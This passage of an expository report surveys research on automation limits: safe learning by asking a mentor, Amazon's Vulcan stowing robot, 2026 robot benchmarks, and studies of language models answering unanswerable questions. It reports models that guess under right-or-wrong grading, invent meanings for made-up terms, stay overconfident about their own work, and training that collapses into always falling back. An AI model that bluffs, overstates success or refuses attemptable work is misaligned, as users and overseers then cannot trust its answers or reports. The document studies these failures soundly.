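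The agent never observes the payoffs, because in real life people see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor. Its shortfall, which theorists call regret, is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues wanted the shortfall to approach zero as the number of steps, T, grows, along with the share of steps on which the agent asks for help.

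To learn anything about inputs on which it has not asked, the agent needs some link between cases. Plaut and colleagues assume that advice about one input is nearly as good for a similar one. If the agent faces input x but does what the mentor would do for x′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step differs from the mentor's by at most

L × (distance between x and x′),

where L is a constant. With L = 0.5 and a distance of 0.01, borrowing the advice costs at most 0.005.

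This assumption is not enough. Suppose the inputs are points on a line from 0 to 1, divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and knowing which one gives no information about the other sections. Suppose also that the wrong action is as harmful as the similarity assumption allows, so that with L = 1 each wrong action carries an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe. An agent that guessed in every section for a million steps would be wrong about half the time and have roughly a 4 in a million chance of avoiding catastrophe. Learning the safe action in 1,000 sections would raise this only to about 13 in a million, although the mentor runs no risk. Plaut and colleagues used a construction of this kind to prove that, in the worst case, any agent whose rate of asking falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe as T grows.

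The construction works because the mentor's behaviour can be arbitrarily complicated. The positive result therefore also assumes that the mentor's policy comes from a known set that is simple enough to learn. One version requires this set to have a finite VC dimension and the inputs not to concentrate too heavily in small regions. Another lets an adversary choose the inputs but requires the set to have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter measure of complexity.

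The agent gives each candidate policy a weight. On randomly chosen steps it asks the mentor and reduces the weights of the policies that disagreed. On the other steps it picks a policy at random, favouring those with high weights, and the policy proposes an action. The agent then finds the input nearest to the current one on which it asked the mentor and the mentor took that same action. If the distance between the two inputs is greater than a set threshold, the agent asks for help. Otherwise it carries out the proposed action.

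Learning from the mentor limits how often the agent acts wrongly, and the distance check limits the loss from each wrong action to L times the threshold. The designer chooses a smaller threshold for a longer run, and Plaut and colleagues proved that the total shortfall then tends to zero as T grows. The rate of asking also tends to zero, roughly because the inputs the agent has asked about gradually cover the space. The shortfall does not shrink during a single run, because risks already taken still count.

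The guarantee depends on how safe the mentor is. If the mentor has a 90% chance of getting through the whole run, the agent's chance approaches 90%. A mentor with a risk of 1 in 10,000 per step would have almost no chance of getting through 100,000 steps, so matching that record would be worthless. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use such a system unless there is a mentor who is nearly always safe. They also assume that help arrives in time to be used and that the mentor's policy never changes, so the model does not cover a radiologist whose accuracy drops during the morning or a clerk who is losing practice.

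The similarity assumption can fail when a small measured difference matters a great deal. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, give the example of spots on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a machine that compared the spots by size would wrongly apply advice about one to the other. They argue that a better encoding would place the two spots far apart, and that the machine needs only the distances, not the encoding. Somebody still has to supply those distances, though, and make sure they reflect the risk.

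The forged invoice is a harder case because its description may be identical to that of a valid invoice, which makes the distance between them zero. A clerk who sees only the description will pay it too, so the program does no worse than the clerk, but the office still loses the money. If the clerk can also examine the paper, their decision depends on information the program doesn't have, and the model no longer applies.

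### Actions that cannot be undone

In the 2024 model, the agent only has to avoid catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues extended the guarantee to agents that must also do useful work in an environment where their actions determine which situations come next and some changes are permanent. They illustrate the difficulty with two doors. One leads to "Heaven", where rewards are high for ever, and the other to "Hell", where they stay low. Without help, an agent can find out which is which only by going through one.

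Some earlier theories measured only how well an agent acted in the situations it reached. An agent in Hell would count as successful, since no action there is better than any other. Plaut and colleagues instead compare two runs from the same starting point, one by the agent and one by the mentor. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent reaches Hell, the full difference counts against the agent at every later step.

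They proved that the average shortfall per step and the rate of asking both tend to zero. The main step in the proof shows that an agent with a small enough total shortfall in avoiding catastrophe also stays close to the mentor in the situations it reaches. This step also assumes that borrowing the mentor's action from a similar situation leads to nearly the same chances for what happens next.

The guarantee takes effect very slowly when cases have many features. With n features, the bound on the rate of asking shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)). With one feature, the bound halves when the run becomes 16 times longer, but with ten, the run must be about four million times longer. Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm is not ready for practical use and acknowledge that requiring perfect distances is like requiring a perfect detector of out-of-distribution cases. The impossibility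 results for detection still matter, because the distance function must contain the knowledge that a detector could not learn from ordinary cases alone.

### Why a machine may guess anyway

Even a machine that can estimate its chance of being right may have no reason to act on the estimate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about language models, the systems behind chatbots. Models first learn to imitate a large body of text, which leads to errors even if the text contains none. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a model at this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such one-off details with regular patterns like grammar, which do not produce unavoidable errors.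 A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, so later training could in principle teach a model to abstain.

The way developers grade models discourages them from abstaining. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and an abstention score 0. A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, which is never below the 0 for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests of language models and found that nine used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for "I don't know".

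If a wrong answer costs k points, the expected score for answering is p − k(1 − p). This is above 0 only when

p > k/(1 + k).

Answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 1/2 for k = 1, or above 9/10 for k = 9. At k = 9, an answer with an 80% chance of being right would lose 1 point on average, and one with a 95% chance would gain half a point. The threshold is the one Chow's rule gives for a rejection cost of 1/(1 + k).

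The penalty can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. Model A abstains on the other 30, while model B guesses and gets six right.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Model A's score | Model B's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 76 |
| 1 | 70 | 52 |
| 9 | 70 | −140 |

Kalai and colleagues want widely used tests to include penalties for wrong answers and to state the confidence threshold for answering in the instructions. A model could then adjust its caution to each threshold, whereas no single level of caution suits every test when the penalty is unstated. They argue that adding a few specialised tests for false answers would not be enough while most prominent tests still reward guessing.

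The mathematics is simple, and the strength of the argument depends on how strongly developers train models towards such scores. Experiments would have to show whether rewarding abstention changes a model's behaviour. Penalties also don't correct a mistaken estimate of p, such as the program's estimate for a forged invoice.

### How the guarantees fit with the impossibility results

The positive results rely on information that ordinary examples cannot supply. This information may be a known gap between ordinary cases and exceptions, a list of candidate rules that includes the true one, or a reliable mentor together with a trustworthy measure of similarity. Without some such addition, no amount of ordinary data provides a general guarantee.

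Whether the added assumption is reasonable depends on the work. The maker of a coin-sorting machine can check for a gap by weighing foreign coins and measuring how far they differ from local ones. An accounts office is in a worse position, because forgers design invoices to look ordinary. Giving the program more valid invoices would not help, but a new source of information might, such as a call to the supplier to confirm the bill.

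## Measurements of how much variation machines can handle

A coin-sorting machine works well partly because mints make all coins of one kind almost identical. Most work involves more variation, and in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, the economist David Autor (2014) described two ways to automate it. The first is environmental control, which Wladawsky-Berger (2014) summarises as engineering the environment to make up for machines' limitations. The second is to build a machine that copes with more variation, which now usually means machine learning.

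Car factories rely heavily on controlling the robot's environment. The production line brings each car body to the same spot, facing the same way, so a welding robot can repeat one movement thousands of times without having to find the car. In Ashby's terms, the factory reduces the disturbances instead of giving the robot more responses.

A conventional program only follows steps that somebody has written down. Autor calls a task routine if people can state its steps fully enough for a computer to carry them out. Many tasks that people find easy fail this test because, as the philosopher Michael Polanyi observed, people know more than they can tell. They can recognise a crumpled T-shirt, for example, without being able to list the rules they use. With machine learning, engineers instead collect many examples with the right answers and adjust a model until its answers match. The variation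 the machine can handle then depends on those examples, and engineers have to measure it because they can no longer read it off a list of steps.

### Amazon's Vulcan

Amazon's warehouses combine both approaches. Small mobile robots drive along a grid of floor markers and carry shelves, called pods, to people at fixed stations. Putting products onto the shelves, known as stowing, was much harder to automate. People still did it by hand more than 14 billion times a year when *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) described a robot for the job. Amazon calls the robot Vulcan.

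A warehouse may hold more than a million different products, and new ones arrive all the time. The pods are fabric bookcases divided into small bins, and each bin already holds a jumble of items. Elastic bands across the front keep items from falling out, but they also get in the robot's way and partly hide the contents from its cameras.

A person first takes each item out of a plastic crate, checks it for damage and removes anything the robot cannot handle, such as liquids. One person can feed three robots. The items wait in a rack with 32 slots until a pod arrives. Cameras photograph the pod, and a program estimates how much room each bin has or could have. The program then chooses an item, a bin and a movement. With up to 32 items and 52 bins, it has as many as 1,664 pairs to choose from, so it can leave an awkward item in the rack until an emptier bin arrives.

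A second machine pulls the elastic bands aside. The robot holds the item between two paddles, whose small conveyor belts feed it into the bin. If there isn't enough room, the robot first pushes the other items aside with a thin metal plank. Force sensors measure the space this creates, and if it is too small, the robot sends the item back to the rack.

Engineers trained the vision system on pictures of bins with the bands in place to produce a map of the same bins without them. They designed the robot's movements by hand, including one that sweeps items towards one wall. The plank is a small-scale form of environmental control, since the robot touches the jumble with a surface whose shape never changes.

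Hudson and colleagues reported more than 500,000 stows in a working warehouse and analysed the latest 100,000 attempts, with human observers checking every outcome. An attempt was unproductive if the robot failed to stow the item but kept hold of it and did no harm. Defects included dropped items, damage and other problems that someone should fix, such as an item sticking out of its bin.

| Movement | Attempts | Successful | Unproductive | Defect |
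|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placing an item in existing space | about 80,000 | 90.7% | 5.7% | 3.6% |
| Sweeping other items aside first | about 20,000 | 66.7% | 23.7% | 9.7% |
| All attempts | 100,000 | 85.9% | 9.3% | 4.8% |

In March 2025, the robots stowed an average of 224 items an hour, and people on the same floor stowed 243. This comparison covers only speed. An unproductive attempt wastes only one cycle, on average 18 to 20 seconds, but a person has to pick up a dropped item. The robots dropped items in 3.8% of all attempts and damaged them in 0.2%. At the defect rate in the table, a robot would cause about 13 defects for every 224 items it stowed, or roughly one every five minutes. Hudson and colleagues wrote that expanding the system would require a disproportionate effort to reduce defects.

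The band machine failed to clear the elastic bands completely in 4.8% of attempts, and these attempts produced 19% of all dropped items. By these figures, about 15% of attempts with a band in the way ended in a drop, compared with about 3% of the others. The robot carried on even when it detected the obstruction, because 60% of such attempts still succeeded and trying took only one to four more seconds. That makes sense if only the robot's time matters. Stopping may be better once the need for a person's help is also counted, and Hudson and colleagues said that the behaviour needed to change.

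Many other drops happened when the robot did not detect that an item had failed to go in. A soft toy in a plastic bag caught on the edge of a bin, bent downwards and slid out. The toy was so compressible that the force sensors registered little resistance. The pages of books could catch on a neighbouring item and fold back. Damage to books during insertion made up 14% of all damage.

The 86% success rate applies only to the items that remain after a person has removed unsuitable ones, and the program has already chosen a promising bin for each. The designers aimed for a robot that could stow 80% of the items in the warehouse. Amazon said that Vulcan could handle about 75% of the types of item it stores, and that it could detect when it was unable to move an item and signal for a person to take over. The share of incoming items it could handle may be different, because some types arrive more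 often than others. The robot could handle at most 90% of incoming items if the other quarter of the types made up 10% of them, and at most 60% if those types made up 40%.

Amazon divided the work by shelf height, not just by how hard the items were to handle. It used its Vulcan robot mainly for the top rows of the pods, about eight feet up, where people need a stepladder, and for items just above the floor, where people have to crouch. Hudson and colleagues estimated that leaving only the top rows to robots would make the human stowers 4.5% faster overall. A robot that is slightly slower than people on average can therefore still be worth using where people are slowest.

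### Robots in 2026

Vulcan has hardware built for one job. Newer systems use general models to control robots on many tasks, and developers have tested them in some settings that vary much more than others. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's most capable model for turning images and instructions into robot movements. A Chinese news report, *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026), reported that a humanoid robot using the model picked car parts with 96% success on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot took metal brackets from bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put each in its assigned container.

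Loose brackets in a bin lie at different angles, but the type of part, the containers and the job varied little. The robot also had a few weeks of further training. 宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, reported that Jeff Cardenas, head of the robot's maker Apptronik, credited this training with a large improvement and said that performance fell only slightly on the real line. Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts or the length of the trial, so outsiders cannot calculate how precise the 96% is.

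Google DeepMind also tested the model on more than 200 laboratory tasks, which varied much more, and success rates differed widely. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives 93% for closing a toolbox lid, 75% for taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table, and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. The comparison model scored zero on the toolbox and dustpan tasks, so the range of tasks machines can handle is growing quickly, but a single average would hide which tasks those are.

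Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) varied the surroundings more systematically. Language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and two three-fingered hands in ten household and light industrial tasks. A model had five practice attempts at each task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes, each with a different room, lighting, layout and task details, such as a new melody to play or a different shelf to reach. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of its 100 scenes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43.

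Astra never failed on three tasks: playing a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. New rooms and melodies made no difference to these results. The three tasks accounted for 30 of its 61 successes, and on the other seven together it succeeded in 31 of 70 scenes. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, whatever the room. The test took place in simulation, so it did not measure how well the models would cope with worn motors or real wet laundry.

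The robotics company XDOF tested a real two-armed robot on 16 tasks, repeating each one 30 times. Another Chinese report, 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), gives GPT-6.2 Astra's average success rate as 41.2%, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in all 143 valid attempts. The repetitions make the estimated success rate for each task more reliable, but the test still covers only 16 tasks.

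Such results go out of date within months. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracked five sets of robot tests and counted the tasks that the best system completed at least 80% of the time. The share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% in the following three months. Playground sells evaluations of robot models, so it has an interest in the subject, but XDOF's results also show rapid improvement. More than half of the tasks still fell short of 80%, and few workplaces could leave a machine unsupervised at that success rate.

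### Difficulty for people and for machines

In simulated tests by Artificial Analysis, every model failed the laundry task, though most adults can load a washing machine. Far fewer adults can spot a checkmate on a chessboard, but a task that required finding and playing a checkmate in one move was among those where some attempts could succeed through reasoning that language models already do well. Every model could walk the robot to its goal without disturbing a package, but only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts.

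Tasks that seem almost identical to people can differ greatly in difficulty for a machine. According to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, Google DeepMind's earlier robot model succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. A likely reason is that the threads of a bulb already in its socket are lined up, whereas a new bulb has to meet the socket at the right angle, an adjustment people make by feel and hardly notice. The same model picked things up from a shelf in 76% of attempts and from the floor in 46%.

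Within a single kind of work, difficulty for people can be a better guide to what machines can handle. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long software tasks take skilled people and then estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that models succeeded less often on tasks that took people longer. The tasks varied in length and subject, but they had clear goals and were mostly scored automatically, so they were tidier than much of the work in a software company. METR's headline measure also reflects a low level of reliability, since a model with an eight-hour time horizon would fail half of the eight-hour tasks. The horizon for 80% success is several times shorter.

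Intellectual work shows the same unevenness as physical work. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and AI has solved other well-known open problems in mathematics. But in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) asked two models to invent a method of training AI and compared the results with a recent human method that neither had seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method.

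These were different models on different problems, and Epoch AI tested only one research task, so the contrast does not establish a permanent limit. One plausible explanation is the kind of feedback available. A computer can check each step of a formal proof with little computation, so a system can try and discard a very large number of ideas. A new training method can be tested only through slow, expensive experiments with noisy results. But ease of checking cannot be the whole explanation, since it is also easy to check whether laundry is in the machine.

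The common rule that people should take the complex cases therefore needs changing. If a mathematician would fail at a hard problem 99% of the time and a machine would fail 50% of the time, the machine should take the problem, however complex it is. If a person almost never failed to put a dish in a rack and a machine failed 95% of the time, the person should do it, even though the task is simple. The cost rule gives the right answer in both cases because it doesn't depend on how impressive the task looks.

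Dividing work by this rule can leave people with an odd mixture of tasks. At Vulcan's station, the person takes jumbled products out of crates and looks for broken boxes and expired dates, which most people can do with little training. The program chooses among 1,664 combinations of item and bin, which would be tedious and difficult for a person. In open-ended research, however, people may keep the part that requires the most expertise. The rule also has to cover checking. A person who could not have solved a problem may be unable to tell whether a machine's solution is right, unless a separate program can verify it, as in formal mathematics.

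### Rare cases in a fixed test

Astra's perfect score on the abacus came from ten scenes. A model that failed 20% of the time would still pass ten scenes in a row about one time in nine (0.8^10 ≈ 0.11). If a system passes n independent trials without a failure, and n is large, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that a machine fails less than once in 10,000 cases would therefore take about 30,000 trials without a failure, and those trials would have to resemble the cases it handles later.

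Vulcan's 100,000 attempts are an unusually large sample, but they provide little information about how the robot handles very rare items. If a type of item turned up once in 10,000 attempts, the sample would contain about ten of them. If the robot dropped all ten, its overall success rate would be only 0.01 percentage points lower than if it had stowed them all. A type of item that turned up once in a million attempts would have about a 90% chance of not appearing in the sample.

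An average success rate also doesn't show how failures are distributed. Suppose a factory uses 25 kinds of bracket equally often. A robot that always failed on one kind and never on the others would succeed 96% of the time, and so would a robot that failed at random on 4% of the brackets of each kind. The factory could fix the first robot's problem by giving that one kind to a person, but the second robot could fail on any kind, so the factory would have to detect each failure as it happened.

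The mix of cases may also change. About a fifth of Vulcan's attempts involved sweeping items aside. If the pods became fuller and that share rose to half, the overall success rate would fall from 86% to about 79%, even if the robot performed each movement as well as before. The engineers could predict this fall because they had recorded results for each movement separately, but the same calculation would not work for a product unlike anything in the sample.

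Test designers can partly make up for this by deliberately adding rare cases. A warehouse could give its robot a thousand soft toys in plastic bags and learn in a day what might take months to learn from normal operation. Such a test measures failure rates only for problems that somebody has already thought of, and it doesn't measure how often those problems will occur in normal operation.

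## Tests of whether AI systems recognise what they cannot do

No test can include every case a machine will handle, so people who rely on it need it to recognise the cases it is likely to get wrong. Researchers have tested AI systems, mostly language models, for this, but their tests often fail to separate four different abilities.

- Calibrated confidence in an answer: of the invoices that the model approves with 90% confidence, 90% should turn out to be valid.
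- Spotting an unanswerable question: if a clerk asks for the total of an order without giving the quantity, the model should point out what is missing.
- Forecasting success: before it starts to reconcile a year's accounts, the model should be able to estimate its chance of getting them right.
- Reporting failure truthfully: if the accounts still do not balance at the end, the model should say so.

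A model may have one of these abilities without the others. For example, it could notice the missing quantity and still be far too confident about ordinary invoices.

A model can be well calibrated without ranking cases usefully. If it gets 60% of invoices right and states 60% confidence in every one, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't show which invoices are more likely to be wrong. Researchers therefore measure ranking separately, usually with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. A random ranking would score 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

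### Confidence in an answer

A standard image classifier divides 100% of its confidence among the categories it has learned, so it has no direct way to indicate that a picture belongs to none of them. In an early study, *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled* (2015), Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune generated images that look like static or abstract patterns to people. Classifiers labelled many of them as familiar objects with more than 99% confidence.

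Language models at first looked more promising. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format. They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they knew the answer. This ability carried over only partly to new kinds of question.

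Developers have since made heavy use of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. If only correct answers earn a reward, this training encourages the guessing that Kalai and colleagues described. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured its effect on confidence. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require facts from several paragraphs. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63%, but its ranking score fell from 0.54 to 0.50, which means its stated confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones at all. On six other sets of questions, its average calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, grew from 0.40 to 0.46.

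### Questions without an answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones. In one unanswerable question, a dog owner asks how much prednisone to give at 5 mg per kilogram but does not mention the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise, ask for an opinion, concern events after the model's training or have no known answer. The team made unanswerable maths and science problems by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary ones. Any response that declined to give a definite answer, including a request for more information, counted as an abstention. A language model marked the responses and was right on 88% of a sample that people had labelled.

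The team tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025. The share of unanswerable questions on which they abstained ranged from nearly all in one dataset to almost none in a set of medical questions. Model size made little difference. Versions of Meta's Llama with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well.

Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, with the ordinary models they were built from. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in maths and science, where this training helps most. Letting the models reason for longer made their answers to ordinary questions more accurate but generally reduced abstention further. An instruction encouraging abstention helped somewhat.

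Two pairs of models are a small sample, but a later study found a similar result. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families. The reasoning versions were again worse at abstaining, relative to how well they answered answerable questions.

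The models often have the information they need to abstain. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that reasoning models typically mentioned the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning and then carried on. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution but fail to abstain.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined the inner workings of ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to find out why models answer unanswerable questions. Before writing its first word, a model gives every possible word a score. The team compared the highest-scoring word that would begin an answer with the highest-scoring word that would begin an abstention. The difference between the two scores separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average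 ranking score of 0.81. But on 27% of unanswerable questions, the word that would begin an answer scored higher. Components in the early layers built up a preference for answering, and later components counteracted it too weakly.

Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small program to read the signals from these components and decide whether the model should answer. Its decisions were correct 12.2 percentage points more often than decisions based on the model's own scores, and it made 2.5 times fewer unnecessary abstentions. Some exceptions may therefore be missed because the machine fails to use information it already has, which is easier to fix than missing information.

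### Invented terms

A question can also presume something false. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) invented more than 60,000 terms and names by recombining parts of real ones, for instance turning "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". They discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents, then asked 23 models about the rest. They counted any response that did not abstain as an error. The results below are for invented terms from medicine, science and law.

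| Model | Error rate when asked whether the term exists | What it means | When it originated | Where it originated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 14.1% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8% | 37.0% | 7.0% | 19.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 2.4% | 41.0% | 30.5% | 43.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% |

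Gemini 3.6 Flash usually recognised that a term did not exist when asked directly, but when asked what such terms meant, it gave meanings for about four in ten. In a workplace, people rarely ask whether a thing exists before asking about it. A clerk would ask when a supplier's "reversion nullius" clause takes effect, and because the question assumes that the clause exists, the system could miss that the case is an exception.

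Llama's low rates for dates and places are partly due to general caution, since it also abstained more often than most models on common, real terms. More reasoning did not always increase errors. GPT-OSS made fewer at its medium reasoning level than at its low one, although Jung and Gonen could count only the runs in which it finished its answer. Web search also helped in many cases, because it often found no match for the term.

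Rare terms matter more in practice than invented ones. Jung and Gonen found that a model's abstention rate on invented terms correlated strongly with its rate on real but rare terms (0.78) and only weakly with its rate on common ones (0.31). A workplace could therefore use invented cases to estimate a model's caution about rare ones, which are hard to collect. An abstention can still mislead the reader, since 11 of the 64 that Jung and Gonen checked by hand contained a false claim about something related.

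In the benchmark *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 18 models and 36 people answered very hard questions and then said whether they could solve them. The score was the share of questions on which this judgement matched the result. On a measure of self-awareness that included this test, the weakest group of people beat the median model by 50.6%. This is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because a person who cannot answer any of the questions and admits it every time scores 100%, while a model that can answer half of them has to work out which half. The measure also included recognising one's own writing, on which the team credited people with a perfect score.

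### Forecasting success on a whole task

If a model can predict that it will fail, it can hand a task over before wasting hours on it. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides indirect evidence on this ability. More than 20 models rated the difficulty of exam questions and separately tried to answer them. Ranking scores for how well each model's difficulty ratings predicted its own errors averaged 0.56, and GPT-5 scored highest at 0.67. But the models were rating difficulty for students, with the right answer in view, and might have predicted their own errors better if asked to.

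In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models estimated their chance of success before attempting tasks, and also at each step while they tried to fix real software problems from the SWE-Bench Verified benchmark. They were generally overconfident. As they worked, most of the OpenAI models became slightly better at distinguishing attempts that would succeed from those that would fail, while the Claude models became worse at it and more overconfident.

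*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) compares agents' estimates from before and after the work. Agents that saw the proposed solution were less well calibrated than agents that estimated beforehand. The paper reports that models' tendency to favour their own writing does not explain the overconfidence.

This is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing truthful reporting, but it does not test it directly. An agent that wrongly judges its program to be correct, and reports that it works, has made a mistake but has not misreported its judgement. To test truthful reporting, researchers would need cases in which the agent has clear evidence of failure, such as an error message in its own log, and would compare its final report with that evidence. Some of the answers in AbstentionBench are relevant because the model expressed doubt in its reasoning but not in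 its final answer to the user.

A model may predict its own success better after the first few steps of a task than from the instructions alone. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports results for two models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, which succeeded in 20% and 37% of attempts at household tasks in a text-based simulation. Before the first step, their confidence hardly predicted success, with ranking scores of 0.56 and 0.60. In one trial, the smaller model gave its confidence as exactly 50% at the start of every task. But in comparisons between different tasks, confidence over the first three steps had a ranking score of about 0.83 for both models.

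In repeated attempts at the same task, the number of steps taken so far predicted the outcome better than the models' confidence did. The step count scored 0.75 for the smaller model and 0.68 for the larger, while confidence scored 0.65 for both. For models like these, a step limit might be as useful a trigger for a hand-off as asking the agent how confident it is.

### Teaching a model to state its confidence

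If the reward causes overconfidence, changing the reward should reduce it. Damani and colleagues had their model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 along with each answer. The reward was 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. At 80% confidence, a right answer therefore received 0.96 and a wrong one −0.64.

If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence q equals p. That maximum is p², which increases with p, so the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right.

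Some penalties for bad calibration lack this second property. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with an even chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. The model would score higher, at 0, by giving an answer that was certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence.

On new questions of the kind used in training, the method gave a calibration error of 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary reinforcement learning. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62% compared with 63%.

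### Teaching a model when to give up

Someone still has to choose a threshold for a confidence figure, and a task with many steps may have no single answer to attach the figure to. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide whether to attempt a task or fall back, using a method called GracefulRL. The method starts from a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and c, a value in between, for a safe fallback. The fallback might be replying "I don't know", undoing changes or passing the task to someone else. With c = 0.8, an attempt is worth making only if it has more than an 80% chance of success, as in Chow's rule with a rejection cost of 0.2.

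Training on this reward with the usual policy-gradient methods can produce a model that always gives up and uses the fallback. These methods have the model try each task several times, then make the choices with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose a model early in training succeeds in 20% of its attempts, and the fallback has a reward of 0.4. Falling back brings a higher average reward at this stage, so training makes it more common. With practice the model might have learned to succeed 90% of the time, but it soon stops attempting the task. Arora and colleagues proved that as the model falls back more often, the maximum strength of the training signal shrinks in proportion to the share of tries in which it does something else. Once the model falls back 99% of the time, that maximum is a hundredth of its full size.

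They demonstrated the collapse in a maze, using a small neural network with 4 million parameters. The network could try to reach a goal or go to a safe square that was much easier to reach. When the reward for reaching the safe square was 0.3 or more, a standard training method soon led the network to go there every time. When the reward was 0.1, the network stopped using the safe square and made many errors. It learned to use both options only when the reward was 0.2, close to its initial success rate, and even then it soon stopped improving.

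GracefulRL replaces the average reward with a different quantity to maximise:

(1 − c) × log(chance of success) + c × log(1 − chance of error).

The logarithm of a number falls without limit as the number approaches zero, so a model that never succeeds gets the worst possible score even if it makes no errors. Raising the chance of success from 1% to 2% improves the first term as much as raising it from 40% to 80%. The incentive to try again therefore stays strong even when the model almost always falls back.

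But the model can learn only from successes that occur during training, and if these are too rare, it can still end up always using the fallback. With c = 0.8 in the maze, this happened when training used 16 or 32 attempts per update, while training with 64 preserved some success.

The formula also changes which behaviour is best. Suppose any attempt at a certain problem has a fixed 20% chance of success and c is 0.8. Under the original reward, the model should never attempt the problem, but the new quantity is highest when the model attempts it a quarter of the time. GracefulRL thus encourages some attempts that are not worthwhile under the original reward, so that the model keeps practising.

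Arora and colleagues applied the method to language models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, which they trained on about 17,000 maths problems. An instruction with each problem set the degree of caution, from always attempting an answer (c = 0) to avoiding guesses (c = 0.8). On AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the larger model's error rate fell from 79.1% at the least cautious setting to 8.9% at the most cautious, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

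These figures imply that the cautious model solved at most 18% of the problems and gave up on at least 73%. When it did answer, it was right no more than two thirds of the time, so someone would still have to check its answers. It had learned to stop making many nearly hopeless guesses. At both sizes, GracefulRL produced more successes and fewer errors than calibration-reward training with a confidence threshold.

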